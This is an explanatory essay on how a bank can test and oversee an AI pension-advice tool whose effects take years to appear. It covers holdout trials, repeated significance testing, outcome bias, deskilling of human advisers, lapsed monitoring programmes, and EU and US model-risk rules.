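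On these numbers, a holdout is justified, but it leaves the 20 people worse off so that others can benefit. The bank should therefore ask clients whether they are willing to take part, then randomise only those who agree. Those who agree may differ from other clients, but the comparison between the two randomised groups will still be fair. Clients in the holdout should keep their normal service, including access to a human adviser, and any feature already known to protect people, such as a fraud warning.

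*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a version of the staggered trial in which teams get a checking tool in random order until every team has it. This is easier to defend than permanently withholding the tool from some teams. But once the last team has it, no comparison group remains, so the design can't reveal a harm that takes ten years to develop.

Good first results are a poor reason to end the holdout when the outcome is slow, though people will want to. In Choi and colleagues' study of automatic enrolment, the first-year estimate was more than four times the long-run one. The bank could reasonably require a benefit at a late step, such as fewer withdrawals after three years, before it offers the tool to the holdout. It should still follow those clients afterwards, because comparing them with clients who started three years earlier can show some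 effects of longer use.

The bank should respond faster to evidence of harm. It should switch the tool off for everyone without waiting for damage to show up in retirement income, just as the heart drug researchers stopped the drug when too many patients were dying.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tool has no effect and the bank tests for a difference at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals as data accumulate, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a threshold of about 1.6% for each test brings the overall risk back to 5%. The bank should choose the test dates and thresholds before it sees any data. Otherwise, a manager who likes the tool could stop testing when the results happen to favor it.

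### Judging a decision before its result arrives

Until clients retire, the bank has to judge advice partly by the reasoning behind it. People find it hard to do this fairly once they know how a decision turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (clearly wrong) to +3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but carried an 8% risk of killing him. The average rating was +0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions.

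*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Outcome bias was large, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still about 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, so warning people about the bias probably isn't enough to prevent it.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can suggest that the decision-maker knew about a danger the evaluator can't see, and that results from many similar decisions can correct the estimated odds. Good records reduce the need to infer what the decision-maker knew from the result. The bank can give auditors everything the adviser knew, hide what happened next, and ask whether the advice was reasonable. A separate team can then check the estimated odds against the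 results of thousands of cases.

Rewarding people for good process may not produce good decisions. In a ten-month forecasting tournament that began in August 2014, researchers randomly assigned people to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of each person's explanations.

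The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and scored them with a version of the Brier score in which lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.5. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The gap between the accuracy and process groups widened over time. Explanations from the process group persuaded readers to change their forecasts more often (10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group), but those changes didn't improve accuracy more than the changes prompted by the accuracy group's explanations.

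Most of these questions resolved within months, so people judged on accuracy could learn from their mistakes. A pension adviser can't learn from retirement income this way. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation, found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on tasks where results depend heavily on chance, and sometimes made it worse.

A well-documented process can also produce wrong advice. Suppose every file shows that the adviser checked the client's age, debts and attitude to risk, then assumed her savings would grow 6% a year. If the true return is 4%, a sum left for 30 years will be worth about 44% less than she was told, but an audit of the paperwork would find nothing missing. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, warn of a related problem: agencies blamed for every failed forecast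 make symbolic changes instead of real reforms.

The mixed group's result suggests a compromise in which the bank judges the reasoning in each file and also scores forecasts that resolve within a year or two, such as whether clients will keep up their new contributions. The bank also needs somebody to challenge the assumptions that all the files share, because comparing files won't reveal them.

### Keeping people able to do the work

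Auditors and human advisers can't catch bad advice if they have lost the skill to recognise it. Researchers still disagree about how quickly experts lose skill. In the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics replied that the study covered only 19 doctors and that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

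AI tools usually recommend an answer and explain it. Some researchers think this is part of the problem. In *Beyond End Predictions*, Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that tools should often supply information that helps people reach their own answer. For example, a pension tool might show an adviser how fees and withdrawals would change a client's income, without recommending a fund.

When a tool does recommend something, its explanation can be designed to teach the user. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. For example, a pension tool might predict that the adviser would pick last year's best-performing fund, and explain why a cheaper one is better. In an experiment with 628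 people, these explanations improved people's independent decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy while the AI was available.

Letting an algorithm choose the form of help has worked less well for learning than for accuracy. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used data from 142 people prescribing exercise for fictitious patients to train an algorithm that decided when to show a recommendation, show only an explanation, or let people ask for help. Versions trained for accuracy improved accuracy in both follow-up experiments, with 316 and 964 people. The version trained for learning led to more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Harvard's engineering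 school reported the accuracy gains in its announcement but left out the weak results on learning.

This difference probably arose because the algorithm received feedback on the person's accuracy after every decision, but feedback on their learning only from questions at the end. An algorithm trained to protect skill over several years would have even less feedback to learn from.

Making help slightly harder to get may protect skill too. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when help was easier to get, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though they may already have been weaker at the puzzles. Later skill was more closely linked to how much reasoning people did themselves than to how many requests they made, so limiting requests alone could fail to protect it. *Designing Against Deskilling*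 (2026) describes a different approach, feedback that prompts users to think about how they are using the assistant, and reports that users who receive it hand over less of their thinking.

Even with these designs, people may need unaided practice, which takes extra time and leads to more mistakes. Suppose an adviser handles 1,000 cases a year, each taking 30 minutes with the tool and 50 without it. Doing 5% of them unaided takes about 17 extra hours a year, or 1% of her working time. If she is right 70% of the time alone and 76% with the tool, she also makes about three more mistakes a year. The bank can avoid most of these mistakes by having her record her own answer, then check it against the tool before she advises the client.

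Practice can do much more harm in riskier work. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) used a simulator to test driving assistance designed to build skill, with 60 learners. It reports gains in unaided skill up to seven times those from ordinary assistance, and 50% fewer collisions than when people practised alone. That is a good argument for practising in a simulator, or on old pension cases, before practising on clients.

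The bank must also measure whether practice works. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* contrasts nuclear reactor rules, which require both practice and periodic tests, with an aviation regulator that encouraged practice without measuring it. Fifty unaided cases a year are too few to judge one adviser, because her score would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. For a team of 40, the standard error falls to about 1 point, which is precise enough to detect a 5-point decline. The test cases need answers that don't depend on future results. For example, a case could test whether the adviser spots a fund that is worse in every market.

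### Why monitoring plans lapse

Managers of fisheries and rivers have tried to learn from slow results since the 1970s through adaptive management, which treats a policy as a deliberate experiment. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts and found that most never led to an experiment, and that the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. He blames a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who wouldn't admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of running the programme.

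Walters helped develop adaptive management, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures. A separate review, *Adaptive management of biological systems*, also concludes that the approach has arguably rarely improved biodiversity.

*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) describes 25 planning exercises that Walters took part in. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those were well designed. In another seven, people kept collecting background data and building more detailed computer models instead of running the experiment. A bank could easily do the same if it quietly gave the tool to the whole holdout group and then kept refining its surrogate index every year.

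The incentives are similar too. Ecological experiments burden people now, while the next generation gets most of the knowledge. Suppose the bank's monitoring costs $300,000 a year, and the manager responsible leaves after two years. She will have spent $600,000 before the three-year withdrawal results arrive. If she had cut the budget, nobody would have noticed a difference while she was there.

Legal duties and public involvement may not fix this. Walters's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* describes a California law that required an adaptive approach to protected marine areas. Many people helped choose the areas, but there was little commitment to monitoring whether they worked.

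A programme can keep monitoring and still fail to learn. *Governing for Learning*, by Johnson and Pine, describes programmes that gather data for years without ever deciding which result would change the policy. Its best counterexample is duck and goose hunting in the United States. Since 1995, managers have compared rival population models with new data every year and used the results to set hunting rules. The programme also showed that its goal, the largest sustainable harvest, was a poor proxy for what hunters valued.

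Hunting rules come up for renewal every year, so the monitoring has an immediate use. The bank can copy this by approving the tool for one year at a time and refusing to renew it without a monitoring report. At $15 per client per year, the plan is affordable but easy to cut, so the bank can also set aside several years of monitoring money before launch.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes tools that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must design these tools to log events automatically, and the logs must normally be kept for at least six months. Developers also need a plan for collecting and analysing evidence about how the tool performs throughout its life (post-market monitoring). Lenders must monitor the tool in use and tell the developer about serious problems. These duties apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027,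 after a delay that became law in July 2026.

Six months is far too short to learn from slow results. A lender that kept its logs for only six months would delete them 30 months before a three-year loan ended, though other financial rules may require it to keep them longer. The Act also requires human oversight. According to Harvard SEAS, Buçinca is concerned that such rules are based on the assumption that a human will catch the AI's errors, which may not happen unless somebody designs the interaction carefully.

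The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to compare models' outputs with real outcomes, keep monitoring models as clients and markets change, document them, and make clear who is responsible for what. It also recommends review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. The guidance advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions, and to monitor vendors' models as well as their own.

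However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The bulletin says regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

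These rules mostly don't cover the pension adviser. The US guidance excludes it if it is a chatbot, and the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include pension advice. Ordinary laws on financial advice still apply, but neither the Act nor the guidance would require the bank to keep a holdout.
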